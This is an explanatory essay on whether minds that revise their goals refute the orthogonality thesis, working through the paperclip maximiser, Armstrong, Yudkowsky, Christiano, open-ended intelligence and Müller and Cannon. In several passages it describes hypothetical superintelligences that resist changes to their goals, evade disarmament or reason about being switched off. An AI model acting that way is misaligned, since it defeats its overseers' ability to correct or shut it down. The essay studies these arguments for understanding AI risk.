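# Do goal-revising minds refute the orthogonality thesis?

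## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what it is to revise a goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence and its goals can vary separately, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. It has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, because if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, someone has to supply them.

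The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom described such a machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

Critics doubt that a paperclip maximizer is realistic. Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build general AI systems. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he expects a mind that can improve itself to tend toward "complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability" and away from fixation on a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence from values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. On this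 view, real minds outgrow goals like making paperclips. Whether that is an objection to the orthogonality thesis depends on what the thesis claims and what it means to revise a goal.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent could in principle combine more or less any final goal with more or less any level of intelligence. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other (hence "orthogonal"), with each point standing for a possible agent.

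An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. John Danaher remarks in a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), that Bostrom's later book never defines "final goal", though the idea is clear enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the thesis's best-known defenders, illustrate the distinction with carpentry in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to their 2025 book. You might learn carpentry because you need a table, while your neighbour learns it because the work is pleasant. Carpentry is then an instrumental goal for you and a final goal for your neighbour, and nothing about carpentry itself determines which kind of goal it is.

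Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which doesn't include the ability to tell which ends are worth having. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis is only about that kind of skill. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

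Some critics reject this definition of intelligence. Defenders of "open-ended intelligence", for instance, count forming goals as part of intelligence. But Bostrom's thesis uses the narrow sense, so an argument about the wide sense addresses a different claim.

The statement has two hedges, "more or less" and "in principle", and both matter. "More or less" covers a few pairings of intelligence and goals that Bostrom concedes may be impossible. A dim system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent also can't be said to have a goal unless the goal connects with its decision-making, which takes processing power. Minds that can rewrite themselves may also face "dynamical constraints". For example, a highly intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

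Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was blunter about the exceptions, writing in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and goals so unwieldy that they severely hamper the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. His revised thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

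Armstrong restricts his version of the thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time within one agent, which he thinks might be hard even to define. This restriction matters a good deal here because an agent that revises its goal moves from one such combination to another.

Bostrom explains what he means by "in principle" in the fourth footnote of his paper. The thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence.

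### Three claims under one name

People use the phrase "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and a good part of the quarrel comes from mixing them up.

The weakest is the possibility claim, that for nearly any goal, at least one possible highly intelligent agent pursues it. If the claim is right, one could in principle build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, to use the standard example. Yudkowsky sets this out in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The claim is only that such an agent could exist, so a design that cannot have the goal does not refute it, because another design might. The article gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework AIXI-tl into something that wants large diamonds to exist in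 the world.

The possibility claim would be contradicted by an inevitability claim, which says that every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up with, or abandons, some particular goal. One of the article's examples is the idea that an AI built to make paperclips would be bound to reflect on this goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. Refuting the possibility claim would require showing that all sufficiently intelligent minds would change in this way, not just some.

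The strong form goes further. It says that an agent can pursue a goal for its own sake with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this by supposing that aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble earning the money. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield and look for plans that yield a lot, while still taking care of needs such as eating. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same questions, and it need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings. Some goals are still impossible for anyone. For example, no payment would enable people to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

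This claim is riskier, and the article describes what would count against it. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser had to stay somewhat dim to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, while a superintelligence working for the aliens' money had no such limit. It would also be in doubt if an agent found it especially hard to work out how to *go on* wanting paperclips. The article doesn't allow that problem to be excluded from the difficulty by definition. So evidence about whether minds can keep their goals bears directly on the strong form, but its bearing on the possibility claim is much less obvious.

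Another claim, the likelihood claim, is about which goals the intelligent systems that people actually build will probably have. On this claim, companies that build superintelligence carelessly will end up with something like the paperclip maximiser. This forecast is not part of the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as the claim that high intelligence does not *guarantee* that a system has any particular final goals. That could be true whether good goals are rare, common or nearly universal among the systems people build.

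The orthogonality thesis does not settle which goals an AI is likely to have. Its defenders have views on this, but they need separate arguments for them, and the views do not obviously agree. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants something simple, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks, most easily instils complex, weird and unintended preferences. They add that this has nothing to do with the orthogonality thesis.

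It is still easy to slide from "possible" to "likely". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about AI do this constantly, and that some go further and treat intelligence and goals as statistically independent, so that knowing how intelligent an agent is would give you no information about what it wants. The post reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility. The polls are too small, and the answers too sensitive to wording, to show much about how common the mistake is. But they suggest that the name contributes to the mistake, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

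Critics move between the claims too. Goertzel writes that intelligence and values "aren't orthogonal", but grants in the next sentence that in theory one could pair an arbitrarily intelligent mind with an arbitrarily stupid value system. His objection is about what happens in practice. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, separates the claims more openly. It concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible, but disputes that such "dumb goals" are the plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition.

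### What counts as revising a goal

"Revising a goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean at least seven different things, several of which leave an agent's final goals unchanged.

The most common kind of goal revision is changing a subgoal. A woman on her way to work finds that her train is not running and takes the bus. She has given up the goal of catching the train and kept the goal of getting to work. Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as new information comes in. A paperclip maximiser would do this constantly, moving from steel to aluminium, or from running factories to studying physics, without changing its final goal.

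Learning what a goal requires can look like a bigger change from outside. Suppose a man wants to be a good friend and for years thinks this means agreeing with people. Then he learns that it sometimes means telling them they are wrong, and he behaves quite differently. The most natural reading is that he wanted to be a good friend all along and was mistaken about what that involved, though he might well say that his values have changed. Bostrom draws the same distinction between our final goals and our beliefs about them, which we want to be able to correct as we come to know ourselves.

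A goal may also need translating when an agent's picture of the world changes. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, called this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or "ontology". If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, the old goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan how to achieve the goal.

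Sometimes the sorting out is trivial. A householder who wants to keep the cold out learns that cold is not a substance and that the house gets cold because heat escapes. He still wants a warm house and buys the same insulation. At the other extreme, LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. Someone whose goal was to serve God finds nothing in the new picture of the world that the goal could refer to, and has to rebuild a set of preferences. The householder keeps his final goal, but the believer loses hers at least partly, and whatever replaces it is at least partly new. Bostrom mentions only the easier sort of case, in which an agent changes how it *represents* its goal to carry it over into the new ontology.

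Agents sometimes change their final goals deliberately, to gain an advantage. For example, a trader who keeps promises only when it pays might notice that people can tell, and that they give their best deals to those who keep their word for its own sake. So he works to become such a person, through habit and the company he keeps, and after some years he succeeds. His final goals have changed, since he would now keep a promise at a loss, but his old goal of profit gave him the reason to change them. This kind of advantage is one of several reasons Bostrom gives for an agent to alter its own final goals.

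Bostrom's everyday case is harder to classify. Someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, predicting that they will love the child for its own sake once it arrives. That could be a real change of final goal. Or the person may already have had the final goal of becoming someone who loves in that way, so the new attachment partly fulfils an old goal.

In drift, a person's final goals change without any decision. Suppose a woman takes an office job to pay for her painting, and twenty years later she lives for the job and has not painted in years. The job began as a means and became an end, while painting stopped being an end. She might have been appalled if someone had shown her this outcome at the start.

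When critics of the paperclip maximiser talk about revising a goal, they usually mean replacing it after reflection. A lawyer who has lived for money asks herself, after a friend's funeral, whether money is worth living for. She concludes that it is not and retrains as a teacher. Unlike the trader, she does not change her goal because doing so serves it, and she does not slip into the change unawares. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the capacity to decide one's own goal "full autonomy". He argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that an artificial mind could have this capacity, and that if it came to understand the world in general, including itself, it might well replace its final goal along the way.

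The lawyer appears to have changed a final goal. But perhaps she wanted a worthwhile life all along and had believed that money would provide one. In that case she is like the man who was wrong about friendship, and only her opinion about the goal has changed. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, and asking her may not help, since she may not know which is right.

Finally, an agent may have no top-level goal to revise. Suppose a man wants to rest, see his sister and clean the flat on a free Saturday. He has no fixed ranking of these, and what he does depends on how he slept and who rings first. If he cleans this week and lies on the sofa the next, he has not replaced one final goal with another. Bostrom allowed for this in 2003. He wrote that human motivation is such a complicated mix of competing drives and ideals that there is often no obvious way to say what our top goal is, and "we might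 not even have one". He had argued that an agent will not deliberately change its top goal, but he meant this for a machine built with a definite top goal and said it need not apply to us.

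## The view that goal-revising minds leave the thesis intact

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept the critics' claim that most minds capable of general thought replace their final goals as they grow. The thesis is about which minds could exist, so a fact about what most minds do cannot refute it.

### What would contradict the thesis

A little notation makes this easier to check. Let L(x, i) mean that agent x has intelligence level i, let G(x, g) mean that x has final goal g, and read ◇∃x as "there could exist an x such that". The possibility claim is then:

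For nearly every g and i: ◇∃x [L(x, i) and G(x, g)]

In words, pick nearly any goal and nearly any level of intelligence, and there could be at least one agent that has both. The critics' observation looks different. With R(x) for "x revises its final goals", it is:

For most actual general minds x: R(x)

The second line doesn't deny the first. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, "actual" leaves out all the minds that nobody has built, and R(x) doesn't mention any particular goal. To contradict the thesis, a critic needs something like this:

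For a large range of g, at some level i: not ◇∃x [L(x, i) and G(x, g)]

That is, no mind at that level could have any of those goals. The range has to be large because Bostrom and Armstrong concede a few exceptions.

Inevitability claims have the right form to contradict the thesis, but they cover every possible mind, so a single possible exception would refute them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also describes a weaker claim, "pragmatic inevitability", which says that almost all feasible methods of developing AI would lead to agents that behave as if they had some particular goal. Both this claim and the possibility claim could be true. Critics who expect real AI development to produce goal-revising minds probably mean something like pragmatic inevitability.

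If researchers watched 1,000 highly intelligent minds that all started out wanting paperclips, and 999 ended up wanting something else, the next mind from the same source would very probably change its goal too. (Assuming no prior knowledge of the rate, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance at 1,000 in 1,002, or 99.8%.) It would be foolish to build another and count on it still wanting paperclips in ten years. The result would also be decent evidence that something systematic pushes these minds away from paperclips.

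Even if 999 of 1,000 highly intelligent minds that want paperclips later change their goals, a highly intelligent mind can still want paperclips. The one that didn't change still wants them, and the other 999 wanted them until they changed.

The case would be harder for defenders if all 1,000 minds changed their goal before becoming highly intelligent, because the sample would then contain no example of the pairing. We could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 minds from this source would reach high intelligence with the goal intact. But that figure applies only to this source, and other people might build minds differently. To show that no mind could reach high intelligence with this goal, someone would have to find out why these minds changed and show that the same cause would operate in every mind. Then they would have to do the same for a large range of other goals.

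The timing matters because Armstrong's version of the thesis is about possible states. If a highly intelligent mind wants paperclips on Monday and healthy ecosystems on Tuesday, with its intelligence unchanged, it has been in two states that combine intelligence and goals in ways the thesis permits. One could fairly reply that a paperclip maximiser is little cause for worry if it keeps that goal for only a day.

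In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) states the more worrying claim by picturing an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where such paths could come to rest. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, he takes the orthogonality thesis to imply that most points in the space are possible resting places. There might instead be fewer, or only one, such as the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes, or none if goals never settle. His version is more demanding than the claim about states, since a mind might pass through a goal without being able to stay there. If reflection led all minds to the same handful of resting places, Armstrong's thesis could still be true while Häggström's version was false.

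The agent's environment may matter as well. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe AIs that rewrite their own goals so that others will trust or fear them. Despite the title, they count these cases only against the claim that more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in *every* environment, not against the claim that it is possible in *some* environment. An AI far more powerful than anything around it doesn't need others to trust or fear it, and they write that the full thesis applies in that environment.

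### Reasons to think such minds could exist

The arguments so far defend the thesis against refutation, but they don't show that it is true. Its defenders also have several arguments in its favour, and some prove more than others.

One argument for this view is that the space of possible minds is enormous. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in design, and all human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist. Yudkowsky calculates that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, a number with about 300,000 digits. Each of these minds is a chance for the claim that *some* mind has a certain property to be true, and for the claim that *no* mind has it to be false.

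This argument helps correct the habit of asking what "the AI" would want, as if there were only one kind. But it is a weak proof, even of logical possibility, because a huge space can still contain no examples of a given thing. On the Arbital discussion page *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Anton Geraschenko compares the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. Someone replying in the same thread grants that the size of the space is not enough to complete the argument.

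Yudkowsky's argument from tractability goes further. It starts with aliens who pay people to make paperclips. To earn the money, people would have to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given factory would produce, and the answers don't depend on why anyone wants to know. So the reasoning that leads to a good plan doesn't depend on the payment. A mind that did the same reasoning, and was built to carry out the best plan it found, would make paperclips without being paid.

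The same goes for activities that seem to need richer motives. A paperclip maximiser without curiosity could still be good at physics. If we can see that research into electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, an equally intelligent maximiser could see this too and would do the research for that reason. The argument doesn't cover goals that people couldn't plan for whatever the incentive, such as making a certain cryptographic function of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible.

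The tractability argument supports physical possibility without appealing to unlimited computing power, because the paid planners are people with ordinary brains. But people who make paperclips for money still have human goals, and the argument's weak point is its assumption that one could replace those goals with paperclip-making without damaging the planning. That seems plausible only up to a point, because human motives also affect which problems get attention. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a related difficulty.

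According to *The Obliqueness Thesis*, people who became more intelligent would revise their beliefs about which aliens were likely to pay and what counts as a paperclip, and their efforts would shift accordingly. So the example shows that someone could plan for paperclips at a given level of intelligence, but not that their target would stay the same as they became more intelligent.

The closest thing to a proof of the thesis comes from formal models of agents. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its mathematical definition works with any choice of reward. Armstrong points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. No computer could run AIXI, but it has computable relatives, such as AIXI-tl, which would need absurd amounts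 of computing power.

The choice of goal is more limited than it looks, because a signal that tracks paperclips is not a paperclip. Armstrong avoids this problem with another thought experiment, in which a supercomputer outside the universe works out the future course of events and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The agent can have any measurable goal.

The simplest formal agents also can't modify themselves, so perhaps self-reflection would undo their goals. Yudkowsky answers with research on "tiling agents", which can build successors that share their goals. By early 2017 this work had produced designs that reflect on themselves, remain stable and still allow a free choice of utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. Their computing time is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. For scale, 2^(2^n) already exceeds 10^308 when n is 10.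 Such designs show that stable, self-reflecting agents are logically possible, which is enough to refute the claim that self-reflection inevitably undoes the goals of all minds, but they leave open what could run on a real machine.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tries to get from these theoretical agents to machines people could build. He starts with physical possibility. He imagines that a being with AIXI's resources and some goal G sets out to design the best agent for achieving G that could exist in our world. If it can succeed, such an agent is physically possible, even though its designer is not.

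A critic can deny the "if". Armstrong replies that the critic must then accept that a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with goal G could not do so, even with a million years and vast resources, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. These are strong claims, but as Armstrong acknowledges, they all follow from the initial claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist. They therefore show how much a critic has to accept without adding evidence that the critic is wrong.

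Armstrong next assumes that people can build human-level AI, and asks what goals they could give it. Human goals already vary enormously, and a digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals. To go beyond human goals, he considers a man with a gun to his head. The man will work hard at almost anything the gunman wants, and he is no less intelligent than before. So a single machine could contain both roles, with a simple component that counts paperclips and threatens the rest of the system if there are too few.

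It is debatable whether paperclips are this machine's *final* goal. Armstrong says informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and the machine passes that test. Someone more interested in its inner workings might say that the threatened part only wants to survive. But Armstrong expects that part, if it is at all like a human, to adopt the gunman's goals before long, as some hostages do. He also suggests starting with malleable goals, like human ones, and using rewards to push them to extremes. In both cases, goal revision produces the strange goals that the thesis says are possible, so it is part of his evidence.

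The last step concerns superintelligence. Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable here, because the process that produces a superintelligence might not be able to reach every goal. One opposing view, "convergence", is that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Another, "incompleteness", is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have.

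He argues against convergence on the grounds that designers who wanted a machine with goal G, and knew its goals might drift, would use every trick they had to prevent this. Convergence requires that they fail for the vast majority of goals. He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. One could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the best action for G. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies that such a superintelligence is possible has to deny that Oracles are possible. This is a good argument, though the combination might be less capable than the Oracle alone, since the human-level AI has to think of the right questions.

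Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build. In an earlier draft, he stated that if we could construct superintelligent AIs at all, we could construct them with more or less any final goals. The published version makes the more cautious claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's goals could be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he argues only against convergence, which is a needlessly strong version of the opposing view. The objection has some force, because Armstrong himself says that his argument works less well against incompleteness. A critic who appeals to goal revision needs only incompleteness, meaning that large categories of goals never persist to superintelligence, whatever the designers try.

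### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

If there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips, then presumably some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yet nobody concludes that false arithmetic is compatible with every level of intelligence. We would expect a mind with that belief to be weak, or to need some elaborate defect to keep it from noticing its mistake. Perhaps the same is true of a mind that wants paperclips.

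Yudkowsky accepts that this objection works against the argument from the size of mind space. It also works against the crude argument that every judgement in a mind has a cause, so a different mind could have a different cause and reach a different judgement. That argument applies to sums as much as to preferences.

The tractability argument, however, applies to goals but not to beliefs about arithmetic. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has two boxes of clips in one warehouse and two in another. If it believes that this makes five boxes, it will promise deliveries it can't make. The false belief spoils its predictions, but its desire for paperclips doesn't, because the desire only affects which of the predicted outcomes it picks. There is also no formal agent that performs well whatever it believes 2 + 2 to be, in the way that AIXI performs well whatever rewards it is given.

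Geraschenko's better example is circular preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If she will pay a penny for each swap, three swaps leave her with the drink she started with and three pence poorer. The size of mind space gives us as much reason to expect minds with circular preferences as to expect paperclip maximisers, but it is hard to see how minds with circular preferences could be very good at getting what they want. So intelligence seems to rule out some patterns of preference, and may rule out others that nobody has found yet.

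The reply in the thread is that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need circular preferences, and that everything people infer from the thesis still follows if it covers only consistent goals. That seems right, but defenders can't keep removing goals from the thesis whenever one turns out to be incompatible with intelligence, or the thesis will be true by definition. They need to say in advance which goals "more or less any" leaves out, as Armstrong does.

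### What an unusual goal might cost

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the other main objection in the comments on Arbital's article. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and that this argument "doesn't speak to efficiency". Real minds have limited time and memory, and some goals might be harder than others to combine with an efficient design.

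Christiano suggested some ways this could happen. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, and it might take constant effort to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of the agent's overall goal. An agent that let its character drift would save that effort. Or the most useful learning algorithms might naturally optimise sensory signals, so an agent would have to devote a fixed share of its resources to redirecting them towards any other goal. Christiano thought human values were much more likely to be lost in these ways than the goal of making paperclips, so he regarded most ways the thesis could fail as bad news.

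Yudkowsky's article argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must believe that researchers can make the impractical formal designs efficient when the goal is to protect sapient life, but never when it is to make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect this. This is a fair answer to that view, but Christiano was proposing that some goals might put an AI at a disadvantage, not that efficient paperclip maximisers are impossible.

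In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano considered two rival projects whose productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still come out ahead about 48% of the time. He called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He also thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even if a paperclip maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient, though he would still have called the thesis "very likely" by that standard.

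On Bostrom's graph, a difficulty of this kind appears as a limit on how intelligent an agent with a given goal can be. If the limit is slightly lower for paperclips than for other goals, then only the most intelligent paperclip maximizers are impossible. That would refute the strong form of the thesis, which says that an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The possibility claim would need only a small exception, unless the limits for many goals turned out to be low.

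In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen rejects the assumption that values and intelligence can be separated. He thinks that an agent built that way would face the "frame problem", the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are around 4 × 10^88 sequences to consider. Living things cope, he argues, because their many values direct their attention to what matters. An agent that valued only paperclips would lack this guide and face too many possibilities to consider.

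Chess is an awkward example for this argument, however, because chess programs play far better than any human with winning as their only objective. They avoid examining every sequence by using shortcuts to pick out promising moves, and these shortcuts are means to winning. Heylighen notes that such shortcuts tend to be specific to one kind of problem, so a general mind might not be able to acquire enough of them in the service of a single goal. But people working for the aliens' money would manage to ignore most of what is irrelevant to paperclips, and Heylighen doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn to do the same.

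### Minds with unstable goals, or none

The arguments for the possibility claim apply to minds with changing goals as well as to paperclip maximisers, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee stable goals or good ones. If one can write any utility function into a formal agent, one can also add a rule that replaces the function every year, or whenever the agent reads a persuasive book. The space of possible minds includes brilliant planners whose goals drift at random, others that let people change their goals, and perhaps some that have no final goals at all.

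The orthogonality thesis does not imply that an AI will keep whatever goal it starts with. When Bostrom discusses predicting an AI's behaviour from its designers' intentions, he adds the assumption that they can engineer it to pursue their chosen goal stably. He also warns that the goals of digital copies of human brains could easily become corrupted during copying or later enhancement. Anyone who expects a paperclip maximiser to keep pursuing paperclips needs a further argument, such as the one that agents have reason to protect their goals.

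The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which was part of what he was defending. Both kinds of machine are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and a person watching one of them make paperclips might be unable to tell which kind it was.

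## The view that general intelligence includes revising one's goals

Goal revision doesn't refute the thesis if "intelligence" is meant in Bostrom's narrow sense, as it has been so far. Some critics want to change the definition. If general intelligence includes outgrowing one's goals, then a machine that never gives up its goal of making paperclips isn't generally intelligent, however well it plans. This is the only way goal revision could contradict the thesis itself, rather than just what people infer from it.

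### Intelligence before there is a goal

Weinbaum and Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, give the fullest version of this view in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They start from a definition that the AI researcher Shane Legg and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, distilled from many others: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition is based on a model in which an agent receives observations, acts, and collects rewards, and its goal determines which states of the world are rewarding.

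Weinbaum and Veitas argue that this definition leaves out the intelligence needed to find a problem in the first place, because an agent with a goal already has a problem to solve. They also think that tying an agent to one goal makes it less general, since it is then good at one family of problems. They call it absurd to solve this with a universal goal that covers everything any agent could want, because any actual course of action that served one part of the goal would work against another. For example, if the goal includes both a warm house and a cold one, the agent has no reason to light the fire. Since an agent needs a particular goal to act intelligently, but any particular goal makes it less general, they conclude that a truly general intelligence must include the process that produces goals.

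They also object that the definition leaves out environments containing other agents whose goals are still forming. When two strangers begin working together, neither may know what the other wants, and each one's goals may develop as they work.

Weinbaum and Veitas propose an alternative called open-ended intelligence, a self-organising process that forms agents and their goals, with no goal given in advance. They draw on the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Gilles Deleuze, who treated individuals as provisional results of a process of formation. Their main example is natural evolution. Nobody set the ancestors of bats the problem of catching insects in the dark, and we can state the problem only because bats exist and solve it. They think evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does.

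They give a similar account of values, comparing them to market prices. When several vendors sell the same thing and buyers haggle at different stalls, prices vary a good deal at first, but the differences shrink as word gets round. Nobody sets the final price in advance, but once it has settled it resists change and guides what people do next. An agent's values likewise begin as conflicting "proto-values" and settle, at least for a while, into something stable enough to count as what the agent wants.

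This is a plausible account of how people come to value things, but the orthogonality thesis is about which values a mind could have. The fact that some minds arrive at their goals gradually doesn't prevent someone from building a mind with a goal already in place.

The two sides also mean different things by "intelligent". Weinbaum and Veitas sketch a measure that combines how strongly the parts of a system affect one another with how many different behaviours the system can show. The first is low when the parts act independently, and the second is low when they move in lockstep. They don't specify how to combine the two. The measure describes a population of interacting elements as it organises itself and includes no goal, so one can't simply treat a score on it as a position on Bostrom's intelligence axis. They present their idea as "complementary" to the usual one. It is an account of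 what it means to *become* intelligent, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't cover.

In remarks quoted in Goertzel's (2015) review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Weinbaum called the orthogonality thesis "deeply flawed" and said that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". But he also said that people can force future agents to follow rigidly defined goals, which he considered very dangerous. If he is right, capable agents with imposed, rigid goals are possible, and this would largely support the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible.

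### A "rogue physical process"

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel applies Weinbaum's idea to the paperclip maximiser. He lists several things people mean by "intelligence", including whatever IQ tests measure, the ability to maximise rewards, and the ability to adapt to unpredictable situations with limited resources. He describes open-ended intelligence as roughly the ability to survive as a distinct individual while growing into something beyond one's present self.

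A paperclip maximiser fails on both counts. Covering the universe with paperclips would destroy the machine as an individual, and nothing greater would take its place. Goertzel adds that such a machine isn't "necessarily impossible", but he would call it a "rogue physical process", comparable to an atom bomb, rather than a form of general intelligence.

That concession abandons the claim of contradiction. If the rogue process can exist and do everything Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximiser doing, then the possibility claim is true of it, whatever we call it. The comparison with a bomb is also misleading in one respect because, unlike a bomb, a paperclip maximiser would by hypothesis be extremely good at anticipating attempts to disarm it.

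It is also unclear how much an open-ended mind revises its goals. Goertzel gives such minds a core goal of keeping their individuality while also transcending themselves, and he says their other goals tend to be subgoals of this. If the core goal stays fixed, an open-ended mind changes only its means, like the woman who takes the bus when her train isn't running. Goertzel would probably answer that this goal is unlike others because it is deliberately paradoxical. Staying the same conflicts with becoming something radically different, so he proposes reasoning about them in a logic that tolerates contradictions. He also allows that a mind might have no top-level motives at all. Still, his main proposal looks a lot like a mind that keeps its goal, even if the goal is unusual.

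In his 2015 review, Goertzel called redefining intelligence along these lines a "rhetorical move" and thought Weinbaum was making it. The description is apt, though he didn't mean it as a criticism, since he preferred Weinbaum's picture of intelligence to Bostrom's.

### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more careful use of the distinction. They accept the orthogonality thesis if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Their target is the argument that people build on it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out like this:

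1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In the first premise, they say, a superintelligence far exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, so the premise is about general intelligence. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

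Müller and Cannon first consider whether "intelligence" could mean general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to care only about paperclips could think it over and stop. A mind that exceeds us in nearly everything should be able to do this too, so they think the second premise, on this reading, would need substantial new arguments to be credible.

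They next consider instrumental intelligence. A chess program can beat any human without being dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They see no reason why a machine that could do this would never ask whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and this distinction seems arbitrary to them.

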